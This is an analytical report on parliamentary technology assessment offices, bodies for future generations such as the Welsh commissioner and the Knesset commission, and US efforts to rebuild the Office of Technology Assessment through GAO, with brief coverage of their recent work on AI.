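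By the time POST became permanent, its users had had twelve years to get used to it. *Science in Parliament* (2013), a journal for MPs and scientists, links its permanence to rising demand, and lists foot-and-mouth disease, stem cells and climate change among the subjects behind that demand. The foot-and-mouth epidemic began in 2001, after the Commons debate, so it cannot have influenced the decision. Ledgerwood's *Armed with the necessary background of knowledge* covers 1964 to 2001 and traces how POST and the Commons select committee on science and technology became a settled part of parliament.

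POST's board sets its programme. According to older EPTA figures, the board had ten MPs, four members of the House of Lords and four outside scientists or engineers. The staff consisted of a director, six specialists and two assistants, with five or six visiting fellows at any time. An office of that size could not produce many book-length assessments like OTA's, and POST became known for briefings of about four pages. These cost little and reach members who would not read a long report, but they leave less room for original analysis.

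The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis, a research institute in Karlsruhe, runs the German Bundestag's office, TAB, under a contract that parliament renews periodically. The Bundestag's research committee decides which studies TAB does, and the institute's researchers carry them out. This arrangement gives parliament access to much more expertise than it could employ itself. It also makes TAB, like POST before 2001, dependent on renewal at a known date, so its supporters can prepare.

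### Institutes that also address the public

The Dutch Rathenau Institute and the Danish Board of Technology aimed to reach an audience beyond parliament. The Rathenau Institute advises the Dutch parliament and is also tasked with stimulating public debate. Its core funding comes from the education and science ministry.

Denmark set up its Board in 1986 and gave it a new legal basis in 1995. The 1995 Act, which Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012) reprints in full, made the Board a self-governing institution with a chair and ten other members. The research minister chose the chair and three members. Trade unions, employers, adult education associations, local government, the research councils and a business council nominated the rest. Members of the Folketing, the Danish parliament, could not sit on it. Parliament and government could suggest subjects,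 but the Board decided its own programme. The Act required it to favour methods that directly involve the public.

The best known of these methods was the consensus conference. The encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences* dates the start of the process to several months before parliament has to deal with a technical issue. It then goes through four stages:

1. **Choosing the panel.** The Board invites a random sample of adults to apply. From those who reply it picks about fifteen people of different ages, occupations and regions, and excludes anyone with special knowledge of the subject or a stake in it.
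2. **Preparing.** The panel spends two weekends reading briefing papers and learning the basics. The members then write the questions they want answered and help to choose the experts. Andersen and Jæger (1999), in *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*, stress this point: the citizens, not the specialists, set the agenda.
3. **Questioning the experts.** At a public conference lasting three or four days, experts with different views answer the panel's questions. The panel can then cross-examine them in front of an audience that may include politicians and journalists.
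4. **Writing the verdict.** The panel withdraws to write a report that all its members can accept, and reads it out on the last day. The experts may correct factual mistakes but cannot change the conclusions. The Board then passes the report to parliament.

A 1993 conference on infertility had a lay panel of 13 and met in the parliament building from 29 October to 1 November, according to Participedia, a database of public participation. The best reason for asking a lay panel about a subject like this is that experts can say how often a treatment works and what it costs, but have no special authority on who should be entitled to it. The panel cannot represent the whole population, however, because it is far too small and its members volunteered. In seeking consensus, they can also end up choosing wording that hides their disagreements.

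The method spread abroad, including to Austria, where Seifert (2006), in *Local steps in an international career*, studied a Danish-style conference.

### Did the conferences change laws?

Advocates credit the early Danish conferences with several decisions. They say the Folketing kept genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme and restricted food irradiation after lay panels had recommended caution on both. The decisions did come after the recommendations, but Danish politicians were already wary of these technologies and might have decided the same way without a panel.

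*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) is the main attempt to measure the conferences' effect. Joss surveyed members of the Folketing by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to measure public awareness of the conferences. Joss concluded that participation supports ordinary decision-making but does not replace it. The study's design could not have supported a much stronger claim. Politicians can say whether they knew of a conference and found it useful, but they cannot reliably say what they would have done without it, and they have reason to speak well of consulting the public. Comparing similar bills with and without a conference would give better evidence, but parliament chose the most contentious subjects for conferences, so the two groups of bills would already differ.

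Participedia's entry on the infertility conference lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as its impact, but lists no change in the law. Blok noted in *Experts on public trial* (2007) that few researchers had examined how the Board's projects worked in practice, and examined one of them, a May 2003 conference on the use of economics in environmental policy. A single case study can follow how citizens and experts deal with each other in far more detail than a survey, but it cannot establish how often conferences affect legislation.

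Evidence on the other offices is limited in much the same way. OPECST counted 240 reports by 2023 and has returned to some subjects repeatedly, which lets it check whether anyone acted on its recommendations. But the number of reports measures only activity, and in the follow-up the office is judging its own work.

### The Danish and Flemish closures

On 15 November 2011, all the Danish parties in the research funding negotiations, from the socialist Red-Green Alliance to the free-market Liberal Alliance, agreed to add 300 million kroner to the research reserve for 2012. They funded 3.5% of the increase by ending the Board's annual grant of 10.5 million kroner.

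The deal took the Board by surprise. The next day its council of representatives received a message, preserved in Folketinget's *Nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet*, repeating a rumour that some negotiators had not understood they were closing the Board. They supposedly thought they were only removing its basic grant and that parliament would have money to buy its services. Directors of other European assessment offices wrote in protest, according to *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011), a notice from Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish organisation for public engagement with science.

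Nobody in government claimed that the Board had done poor work. The research minister, Morten Østergaard, told a parliamentary committee that the closure was a matter of priorities, not a criticism (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Svar på L 79*, 2012). The committee praised the Board's independence and fresh thinking but recommended that Folketinget pass the abolition bill unchanged.

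The Board continued as a private foundation with some start-up money from the state. It asked for a special status or a programme it could draw on, and Østergaard refused both. He said it would have to compete for work like anyone else, and added in a further answer to Folketinget that a fixed state grant would defeat the purpose of the closure. To keep the foundation in EPTA, which requires a link to parliament, a committee arranged for two members of parliament to join its council for 2012 and 2013. Under Folketinget's *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet* (2012), any committee that wanted the foundation's help on a project would have to apply to parliament for the money. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, the foundation has been only an associate member of the network since 2017 and took the name Democracy X in 2024.

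A month before the Danish deal, the Flemish parliament had decided to close its own institute because it did not think a parliament should pay for research. The Danish parties' reason was nearly the opposite. They gave up assessment because they wanted more research. Their decision was not an attempt to shrink the state, since a centre-left government led it and the same agreement committed the parties to keep public research and development spending at 1% of GDP or more.

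### Why some offices lasted

Legal status explains little of the difference between POST and the Danish Board. The Board had its own Act of parliament, but the Folketing repealed the Act within months of ending the Board's funding. POST became permanent through decisions of the two Houses alone.

The source of funding probably mattered more. POST is funded from parliament's budget, and its board includes members of both Houses who would notice if it closed. The Danish Board's grant came from the research budget, where it competed with laboratories and universities, and the law kept members of parliament off its board. When the parties needed savings, none of the politicians negotiating them was responsible for the Board. The years of temporary funding may also have helped POST, because each review forced members to consider what they used the office for, whereas the Danish parties settled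 the Board's future as one item in a much larger deal.

The Rathenau Institute has lasted even though it also depends on a ministry and addresses the public, and Norway's Board of Technology has lasted too. Congress closed OTA despite the legislators on its board and its place in the legislature's own budget, both of which POST also has. Such protections give an office better defenders, but there have been too few closures to tell how much they help.

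The network has grown despite the losses. EPTA counted 23 members in November 2026, and its full members now include Spain and Luxembourg. EPTA's *Full Members* has no Flemish entry, but Wallonia, also in Belgium, is an associate.

### Work on AI in 2025 and 2026

OPECST published a large report on AI in November 2024, after a rare joint request from the bureaux of both chambers. The summary, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), opens by describing AI as a source of both irrational fears and inflated hopes. The office held a public hearing on AI on 2 April 2026, and four weeks later the rapporteurs presented seven recommendations. In 2024 they had identified AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, as something to watch, and they now treated them as a major development.

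Most of the recommendations concern France's position in the industry. The rapporteurs wanted support for French research and start-ups, varied research directions, and smaller models that use less energy. They also called for better estimates of AI's climate impact, training in schools and workplaces, and action against employees' hidden use of AI tools. The last recommendation, strict enforcement of French and European AI rules, is the only one that deals with AI's dangers to the general public. None of the seven covers testing the most capable models or preparing for a loss of control over them.

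TAB's recent programme covers more of the risks. EPTA's *News from Members* lists new German projects on the potential and risks of AI agents and on the use of AI in drafting laws. TAB also published a brief on AI, biological research and the spread of bioweapons. POST has written about the effects of screens and AI on children and young people. A project on digital autonomy is the closest to the subject among the Rathenau Institute's new projects.

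The offices produced a joint report on AI and democracy in 2024. They chose energy for 2025, and the main topic of their November 2026 conference in Athens was urban transport.

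## Public bodies for future generations and long-range planning since 1993

Since 1993 a few governments have created bodies to study how policies of any kind may affect people who will live later. Their scope includes motorways, pension reforms and nuclear waste stores, whereas technology assessment offices start from a particular technology. Unlike those offices, a commissioner for future generations also has to take the side of people who cannot yet vote, lobby or sue.

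How much such a body achieves depends partly on its power over others. The main examples range from a unit that can only advise to a commissioner who could delay a bill.

| Body | Strongest formal power | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's foresight units, since 1995 | Advice to ministers and officials | Still at work, after several reorganisations |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | The government must submit a report on the future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply | Permanent since 2000 |
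| Wales's commissioner, under an Act of 2015 | Public bodies have a legal duty to consider the long term and must answer the commissioner's recommendations | Still at work; a parliamentary committee wants stronger powers |
| Hungary's ombudsman, since 2008 | Investigation of complaints, with a right to information | Reduced to a deputy's post in 2012 |
| Israel's commissioner, 2001 to 2006 | Enough time to examine a bill, which could delay it | Closed after one term |

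### Advice inside the executive: Singapore

Singapore's defence ministry began using scenarios in the 1980s. In 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister, which wrote national scenarios every few years for ministries to use. The SARS epidemic of 2003 showed that a handful of scenarios cannot cover every shock, so the government added a software-based horizon scanning programme. In 2009 it added the Centre for Strategic Futures, a small think tank now part of the strategy group in the Prime Minister's Office.

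These units work beside the officials who set priorities across ministries, so their findings can reach those officials easily. However, they are not independent of the government, and much of their work stays internal, which makes their influence hard to judge from outside. Their survival is weak evidence for the design, because the same party has governed Singapore since 1959 and no new government has had the chance to close them.

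### A duty to report: Finland

Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession. It has 17 members, and its counterpart in the cabinet is the prime minister. At least once a term, the government must send parliament a report on long-term prospects and its own targets. The committee's main task is to prepare parliament's response, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*. A prime minister therefore has to put in writing what the government expects and wants beyond the next election, and members of all parties can then criticise those expectations and aims.

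Beyond that report, the committee chooses its own subjects. EPTA records that it has a modest research budget and a permanent scientific expert. It advises other committees on request but does not usually handle bills. In the parliamentary term that began in 2015, the government's futures reports dealt with the future of work.

The committee began as a temporary body. In December 1999 parliament's constitutional law committee narrowly opposed making it permanent, but the full parliament approved the change by 96 votes to 73. Its lack of power over legislation may have helped it since then, because ministers have no reason to fear it. In *Revamping the Work of the Committee for the Future*, a paper the committee published, Tiihonen (2011) called its powers "adequate and very permissive" and advised it to keep its character as a parliamentary think tank.

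The drawback of this arrangement is that the committee's effect is hard to identify. The committee publishes reports, holds hearings and receives replies from the government, but a government can reply without changing what it does.

### Duties on other bodies: Wales

The Welsh parliament, now called the Senedd, passed the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act in 2015. The Act sets seven goals, including a healthier, a more equal and a more prosperous Wales. Councils, health boards, fire services and other public bodies must do as much as they can towards those goals. They must also work in five ways:

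- balance short-term needs against long-term ones;
- prevent problems from occurring or getting worse;
- involve the people affected;
- collaborate with others;
- consider how their objectives affect one another.

A council that wants to close a swimming pool, for instance, has to consider residents' health in twenty years' time as well as this year's savings, and has to involve the people who use the pool, but it can still close it. Caer Smyth of Cardiff University told a Senedd inquiry that some of the duties looked open to challenge in court, but that they govern how a body decides rather than what it decides. Environmental groups told the same inquiry that nobody had yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) sets out this evidence.

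The Act gives ministers a reporting duty like Finland's. They must publish a Future Trends Report within 12 months of each Welsh general election (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026). The Auditor General examines how public bodies set their objectives, while the commissioner advises them and promotes the Act.

The commissioner's strongest tool is a review under section 20 of the Act. The body under review must take part, supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it does not have to carry them out. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, conducted two such reviews and told the committee that the threat of one had sometimes been enough to produce action. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, found it unclear whether the reviews themselves had changed anything. Howe's successor, Derek Walker, had not used the power when the committee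 reported in March 2026, but the commissioner's website now has a page for a 2026 Section 20 Review called Project Ynni, the Welsh word for energy.

Money limits the reviews more than the law does. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. Earlier reviews drew on the office's reserves, but Walker said that new accounting rules no longer allowed the office to hold any. Because the Welsh government funds the office, ministers can decide whether the commissioner can afford to investigate public bodies, including their own departments. The committee called this unacceptable and wanted the Senedd to consider taking over both appointing the commissioner and funding the office.

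### What the Welsh reviews found

After ten years, the Auditor General concluded that the Act had changed conversations and some decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Audit Wales, the Auditor General's office, found good examples but also public bodies that had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. The health system had more progress to make than most. The Auditor General had asked for a review of the obstacles in 2020, and complained in 2025 that the government had not acted on this as hoped.

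The Senedd's own reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2021 its Public Accounts Committee found that public bodies faced a confusing set of overlapping partnerships. In 2026 the Equality and Social Justice Committee found that little had changed, and asked the next government for a rapid review of the Act, with draft findings by June 2027. The committee also took a middle position in a long argument about enforcement. Howe, Walker and the Auditor General wanted to keep a law that encourages change, while critics thought it was too weak. Mick Antoniw, a committee member and former counsel general, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. The committee recommended that the government consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court, but not issue orders to them.

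Walker and the Auditor General both wanted the government to protect money for prevention, such as spending that keeps people out of hospital. Ministers had already refused this change, which might have cost them most, saying that earmarked funds would reduce public bodies' freedom to manage their own budgets. The concern about local control is fair, but the refusal leaves prevention competing for money every year with services that voters already use.

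Despite the many reviews, evidence on results is limited. Many witnesses were organisations that have duties under the Act or work closely with the commissioner. The committee also heard from nearly 350 members of the public, most of whom had not known about the Act but liked its aims once someone explained them. Several witnesses, including Howe, said it was hard to show that the Act had caused any particular decision.

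### The M4 relief road

The best-known test of the Act's influence was the Welsh government's plan for a relief motorway south of Newport to take traffic off the M4. The route would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Howe objected at the public inquiry and disputed the government's reading of the Act. The planning inspector still recommended building the road, but in June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, refused, citing mainly the cost and the damage to the wetland.

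Howe's objection put the long-term case against the road on the record, and the Act gave Drakeford a respectable framework for refusing a popular project. But he could have refused it on either of his grounds without the Act. His predecessor as first minister, Carwyn Jones, had promoted the road while the Act was in force and maintained that it was compatible with the Act.

In October 2026 Welsh Labour, which had cancelled the road, again backed one (Mansfield, *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road*, 2026). The Plaid Cymru government has ruled out the old route but announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4*, 2026). Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026).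 Labour has supported the road, cancelled it and supported it again under the same Act, so the Act was probably a supporting reason for the 2019 cancellation and not the deciding one.

### Powers to investigate and delay: Hungary and Israel

Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations had more independence than the Welsh commissioner. Parliament elected the commissioner to a six-year term by a two-thirds majority, on the president's proposal. The post covered the environment, climate and sustainable development. Like Hungary's other ombudsmen, the commissioner could investigate complaints, demand information from public authorities and report to parliament every year. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, an article written after the first annual report, called these "strong and very specific" powers.

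Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in May 2008. On 1 January 2012 a new constitution came into force, and parliament merged the separate ombudsmen into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Fülöp became a deputy with a staff of four and resigned that August. In *The End of a New Hope*, Kiss (2012) called the office's first four years a great success, but the piece appeared on the website of a network that Fülöp had helped to found. The office did have limited success in shaping legislation.

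Parliament still elects an Ombudsman for Future Generations after the demotion, according to AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, the merged office's own account. The commissioner and the deputy can give opinions on draft laws, and people can petition them about violations of their rights. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development notes that such a petition can lead to a review by the Constitutional Court. But the deputy can no longer run an independent office and has lost most of the staff, and with them much of the capacity to investigate.

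Israel placed its commissioner inside its parliament, the Knesset. An ad hoc Knesset committee chose the commissioner, and the Speaker made the appointment. The first and only holder was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee. The remit included the environment, natural resources and science. The commission could also initiate bills, according to a paper published by the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that campaigns for such bodies.

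The commission's influence came mainly from its role in other people's bills. Shoham could examine any bill, speak in committee and attach an opinion to the text. Most importantly, the commission had a right to enough time to prepare that opinion, as the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) explains. A budget bill has a deadline and other bills compete for time before a session ends, so a sponsor who could not wait three weeks had good reason to negotiate with Shoham first. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* cites the World Future Council's description of this power to delay as an informal veto.

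The commission closed in 2006, at the end of Shoham's term. Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, two academics who gave evidence to the Senedd committee, cited it as a warning. They believed the commissioner's considerable powers, including the ability to delay legislation, led to the end of the post.

### Do powerful bodies close sooner?

The five cases fit the idea that bodies with the power to hold up decisions do not last long. Israel closed its commission after five years and Hungary demoted its ombudsman after less than four, while the three bodies without this power still operate. The idea is also plausible because a minister notices at once when a bill is held up, but the people the delay may protect are not yet alive to object when the office closes.

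Five cases prove very little, however. If power had nothing to do with survival, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two losses would fall on the two strongest bodies. The calculation also depends on which bodies are in the sample. The US Office of Technology Assessment, the Danish Board of Technology and the Flemish institute could only advise, and all three lost their public funding. Including them makes five losses among eight bodies, and raises the chance that both strong ones would be among the five to about 36%. Adding the surviving offices in France, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway lowers it to about 13%. None of these figures is a proper test, because people formed the idea by looking at Israel and Hungary.

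The timing is somewhat better evidence. The American and Danish offices each lasted more than twenty years, much longer than the Israeli and Hungarian posts kept their original form. But Hungary and Israel had other reasons to act when they did. Hungary reorganised all its parliamentary ombudsmen under a new constitution, so Fülöp's powers may not have been the target. In Israel, the commissioner's fixed term had ended, and parliament could let the post lapse by not filling it.

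Public bodies with strong powers can also survive. The Senedd committee's report describes the Welsh Language Commissioner and Britain's Information Commissioner as regulators that can enforce legal standards, the strongest of its three types of commissioner. Their standards cover a defined subject, and Welsh speakers or people whose data a company has leaked can complain on their own behalf. A guardian of future generations has a remit that covers almost every policy, and the people it represents are not yet alive. Strong powers may be harder to sustain when the remit is so wide.

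A short-lived institution can still succeed. A commissioner who improves ten important laws in five years may do more good than a committee that publishes reports for thirty. Nobody has measured the effects of Shoham's changes to laws well enough to make that comparison.

### By what right?

Even a guardian for future generations whose office survives may have no right to its powers. In a democracy, people accept laws partly because they can dismiss the representatives who make them. Future people cannot appoint a guardian or dismiss one who gets their interests wrong. A guardian may therefore present personal opinions as the wishes of future people, and those opinions can conflict. A guardian worried about radioactive waste would oppose a new nuclear power station, while one worried about the climate might demand it.

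Much of the philosophical discussion appears in Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries's collection *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016). Simon Caney's chapter answers the objection largely through design. Caney proposes five reforms:

- a government manifesto for the future;
- a regular day of parliamentary debate about it;
- a parliamentary committee for the future;
- an independent advisory council;
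- indicators of how well governments perform over the long term.

Elected politicians would still make the decisions but would have to explain them. Finland already has something close to the manifesto and the committee. This approach addresses the concern about authority, but it relies on politicians being embarrassed by a bad record, and the Welsh experience suggests that many are not.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill go further and propose citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, with an explicit mandate to represent future generations, and eventually an upper house of parliament with the same task. Their starting point is that parliaments already make decisions for future people without giving them any say. Members chosen by lot would not have to win elections or please donors. However, they would still have present-day interests, such as their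 own mortgages and pensions, and future people could not dismiss them, just as they could not dismiss a commissioner.

Defenders of guardians also point out that democracies already give power to unelected judges and central bankers. The comparison works best where parliament has set a standard that outsiders can check. Anyone can see when a central bank misses a 2% inflation target, but nobody can show that a commissioner has misjudged what people will want in 2080. It is easier to defend letting an unelected body delay decisions than letting it make them. The unelected House of Lords can delay most British bills for about a year, but the elected Commons can still pass them in the end. Israel's commissioner could likewise slow the Knesset but not overrule it. The Senedd committee's proposal also would not let the commissioner decide, since a judge would rule on the commissioner's case under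 a law that elected members had passed.

In some countries without a guardian, people have gone to court themselves. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) lists well-known cases from the Philippines, the Netherlands, Colombia and Germany. Such cases need living claimants, which raises a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A large policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or so the people alive will be different individuals from those who would have lived under another policy. If their lives are worth living, they cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit concluded that leaving a worse world is still wrong, but not because it harms particular people. Laws such as the Welsh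 Act avoid the puzzle by protecting the needs of whoever is alive later.

Governments have more readily endorsed the aim of protecting future generations than given anyone the power to pursue it. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In this non-binding declaration, they promised to take the interests of future generations into account and to make more use of foresight. They noted the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy but did not create the post, and they left a review of progress to the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

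### Technology and AI

Finland's committee has done the most on technology, because it is also parliament's technology assessment body. In 2018 it published a long study by the futurists Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi that ranked 100 emerging technologies, including neural networks and self-driving cars, by how much they might change society over the next twenty years. Such a ranking helps a parliament decide what to study next, but it does not assess the risks of any one technology as deeply as a full TAB report does. Hungary's ombudsman has concentrated on the environment, and Israel's commission closed long before AI became a major political issue.

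In Wales, AI and digital technology are an area of focus in the commissioner's strategy for 2023 to 2030. The strategy seeks benefits in healthcare, transport and education, but also warns that almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills, according to KHub's *Cymru Can* (2024). The commissioner's latest annual report, *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), devotes three pages to AI. In February 2026 the commissioner urged the Welsh parties to set up a "Committee for the Future", according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'* (2026).

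In November 2026 Commissioner Walker called for a pause in approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards are in place (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). This was Walker's most forceful step on AI, though it concerns land and energy more than the models themselves. In early December a countryside charity backed the call and wanted the pause to last until someone had assessed the centres' combined effect on the environment (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). The Act does not give Walker the power to stop a data centre. Planning authorities and ministers make that decision, and they must consider the long term but may still approve the centres.

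## Attempts to rebuild technology assessment in the US Congress, 2002 to 2026

After closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, Congress turned first to the National Academies, the private bodies that advise the government on science. The number of reports it requested from them rose from about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, but had fallen back to the old level by 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Congress then turned to its auditor, GAO, called the Government Accountability Office since 2004.

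### Pilot assessments at GAO

In 2001, the negotiators on Congress's own budget let GAO spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technology, and GAO chose biometrics, which identifies people by features such as fingerprints or faces. GAO used its usual audit methods but also held two meetings where 35 outside experts discussed the technology and its effects on privacy. It published the study in November 2002.

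External reviewers concluded that GAO "did a very good job", as Graves and Schuman report, but warned that technology assessment needs a very different culture from auditing. An auditor can check an agency's spending against its records, while someone assessing how police may use face recognition in ten years has no such records and must weigh uncertain effects and competing values.

The work grew slowly. Congress put its wishes in the reports that accompany spending bills instead of passing a law giving GAO this task. In 2004 a Senate committee wanted to limit new assessments to subjects that the leaders of both chambers supported. Congress provided $2.5 million for 2008, then gave no direction in its reports for 2011 to 2014. CRS lists only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020, with none between April 2005 and July 2010, so Graves and Schuman overstate GAO's output when they describe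 it as a few reports a year.

### The GAO team since 2019

In 2018 Congress encouraged GAO to set up a more prominent office for technology assessment. GAO announced its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) in January 2019. The team began with 49 staff and now has more than 100, according to Transformer's June 2026 article *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The staff include engineers, chemists and biologists, who work alongside GAO's policy analysts.

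The team's main products are technology assessments. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes a GAO statement that it had published close to 40 of them since 2019, or about six a year. OTA released around 50 reports a year at its height, although not all of them were full assessments, according to *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019). GAO also publishes short explainers called Spotlights, including a two-page one on AI agents in September 2025. In November 2024 it issued its first horizon scan, on technologies that could affect Americans within ten years, and it plans to publish one every year.

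GAO's early assessments lacked an analysis of policy options, one of the most useful features of OTA's assessments. GAO added policy options to its methods in a December 2019 handbook and now describes them as a normal part of an assessment.

Only part of the team's capacity goes to the kind of work OTA did. In early 2020, the team spent a little less than half of its resources on technology assessments and the rest on auditing federal science programmes, writing guides on matters such as cost estimates, and developing new audit techniques. If that share has held, roughly fifty people now do the work for which OTA had up to 143 permanent staff.

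The team is better protected than OTA was in one respect. The head of GAO, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, and Congress can end that term early only by impeachment or, for limited reasons, by a joint resolution. But the Comptroller General controls the team's staff and budget, and no statute requires GAO to keep the team. Unlike OTA, the team also has no board of legislators to defend it. GAO gives priority to work required by law and then to requests from party leaders and committees, so an ordinary member can rarely get a study.

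### Attempts to reopen the old office

CRS records these attempts to fund OTA again, or to pay for a substitute inside GAO, up to 2019:

| Year | Proposal | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | Bills by Rush Holt, a Democrat and physicist, with 87 and 65 co-sponsors | $20 million a year | No action after referral to a subcommittee |
| 2004 | Amendment for an assessment centre inside GAO | $30 million | Rejected by the House |
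| 2007 | Energy bill by Chuck Hagel, a Republican senator | $25 million a year | No action after referral to a committee |
| 2011 and 2014 | Amendments by Holt | $2.5 million each | Rejected by the House |
| 2016 to 2018 | Three amendments by Mark Takano, a California Democrat | $2.5 million in 2016 and again in 2017 | Rejected by the House, in 2016 by 223 votes to 179 |
| 2019 | The House's spending bill for Congress | $6 million | Left out of the final law |

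The 2019 attempt came closest to succeeding. That year, Takano and the Republican senator Thom Tillis also introduced nearly identical bills that would have renamed the office, opened it to requests from any member, and let staff give members quick advice without the board's approval. Neither bill got out of committee.

### Strengthen GAO, revive OTA, or do both

Graves and Schuman set out three options in their 2020 paper for Harvard's Ash Center. The first is to strengthen the existing GAO team, which has shown that it can do the work and has firm support in the Senate. They worried that GAO's bureaucracy would hold the team back, and suggested giving it a separate budget line and a legal guarantee of research independence.

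The second option is to revive OTA with new rules. A separate office would be free of GAO's audit culture and better placed to deal with ethical questions, such as whether parents should be allowed to edit an embryo's genes. But it would need new funding and have to overcome conservatives' distrust of the old office. Graves and Schuman proposed a weaker board, more attention to market solutions, and freedom for the director to start some studies looking 10 or 20 years ahead. They also wanted a new name, partly to give members who had opposed OTA an excuse to change their minds.

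Graves and Schuman preferred to have both GAO and a smaller new office assess technology. GAO would assess federal programmes and spending, where it has expertise and authority over agencies, while the new office would study emerging technologies and the regulation of private companies. With face recognition, for example, GAO would examine whether the border agency's system works and is worth its price, and the new office would study whether shops should be allowed to scan their customers. The division is sensible but hard to maintain for AI, because the government buys the same models that it may want to regulate. Graves and Schuman expected some overlap and would have left the agencies' directors to settle it with whoever requested the study.

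A 2019 study that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended a stronger GAO team, more quick advice from CRS, and a new science adviser for Congress. It did not evaluate reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, told a House committee that revival would not be a terrible idea, but that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that".

### The threat to GAO in 2025

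Relying on GAO also ties technology assessment to GAO's political disputes. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to restart OTA. The next month, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's budget by 49%, or $396.5 million. The committee's Republican chair, Tom Cole, said the cut would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives" (Duffany, 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*). Democrats saw the cut as punishment for GAO's findings that the White House had illegally withheld money Congress had approved.

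The dispute had little to do with technology, but the cut would still have hurt the team. Gene Dodaro, then the Comptroller General, warned that GAO would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and reduce its investment in science and technology. Duffany went further and said the team faced functional abolition, but a GAO spokesperson said it would continue. Congress did not adopt the cut. In November 2025 it kept GAO's funding at about the previous year's level and gave OTA nothing.

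### Two drafts from the biotechnology commission

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had created, offered members of Congress two draft bills on scientific advice. NSCEB links both bills to the same recommendation in its April 2025 report, so they are meant to work together.

NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the GAO team into law, so that a future Comptroller General could not dissolve it. The main changes are:

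- staff would have "complete research independence", the guarantee that CRS already has inside the Library of Congress and that Graves and Schuman had recommended for the team;
- any member of Congress could request work, and the director could start some studies under GAO's rules;
- horizon scanning would become a legal duty;
- GAO's budget request would show the team as a separate item, prepared by the team's director;
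- Congress could provide up to $13.4 million a year, and would have to decide after ten years whether to renew the office.

The team's independence would be limited because the Comptroller General would still appoint the director and staff. GAO expected to spend $15 million on the team's staff in 2020, when the team had about 70 people, so $13.4 million would not cover today's team unless GAO added its own money. A separate budget item would let appropriators protect the team while cutting the rest of GAO, but it would also make the team easier to single out for cuts.

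NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the science adviser position proposed in 2019, with a small office. Two congressional committees would recommend six candidates, three from CRS and three from the GAO team. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, a senior member of its majority party, would appoint one of the candidates for a renewable five-year term. If the adviser came from CRS, the deputy would have to come from the GAO team, and vice versa.

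The office would answer requests from committees and members, hold monthly briefings, help committees hire technical staff and keep a database of science fellows available to work in Congress. It could require federal agencies to supply information unless the law forbade it. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes the office mainly as a hub that would direct questions to CRS or GAO and do extra research when neither covered the subject.

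The adviser would be more exposed to political pressure than the Comptroller General. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by a simple resolution, and when one party controlled both chambers, its leaders could make the appointment without the minority's agreement. Choosing the adviser from serving nonpartisan staff reduces that risk. The monthly briefings would include contributions from technology industry leaders, which is odd for an office meant to give Congress independent advice. The draft does not authorise a specific sum.

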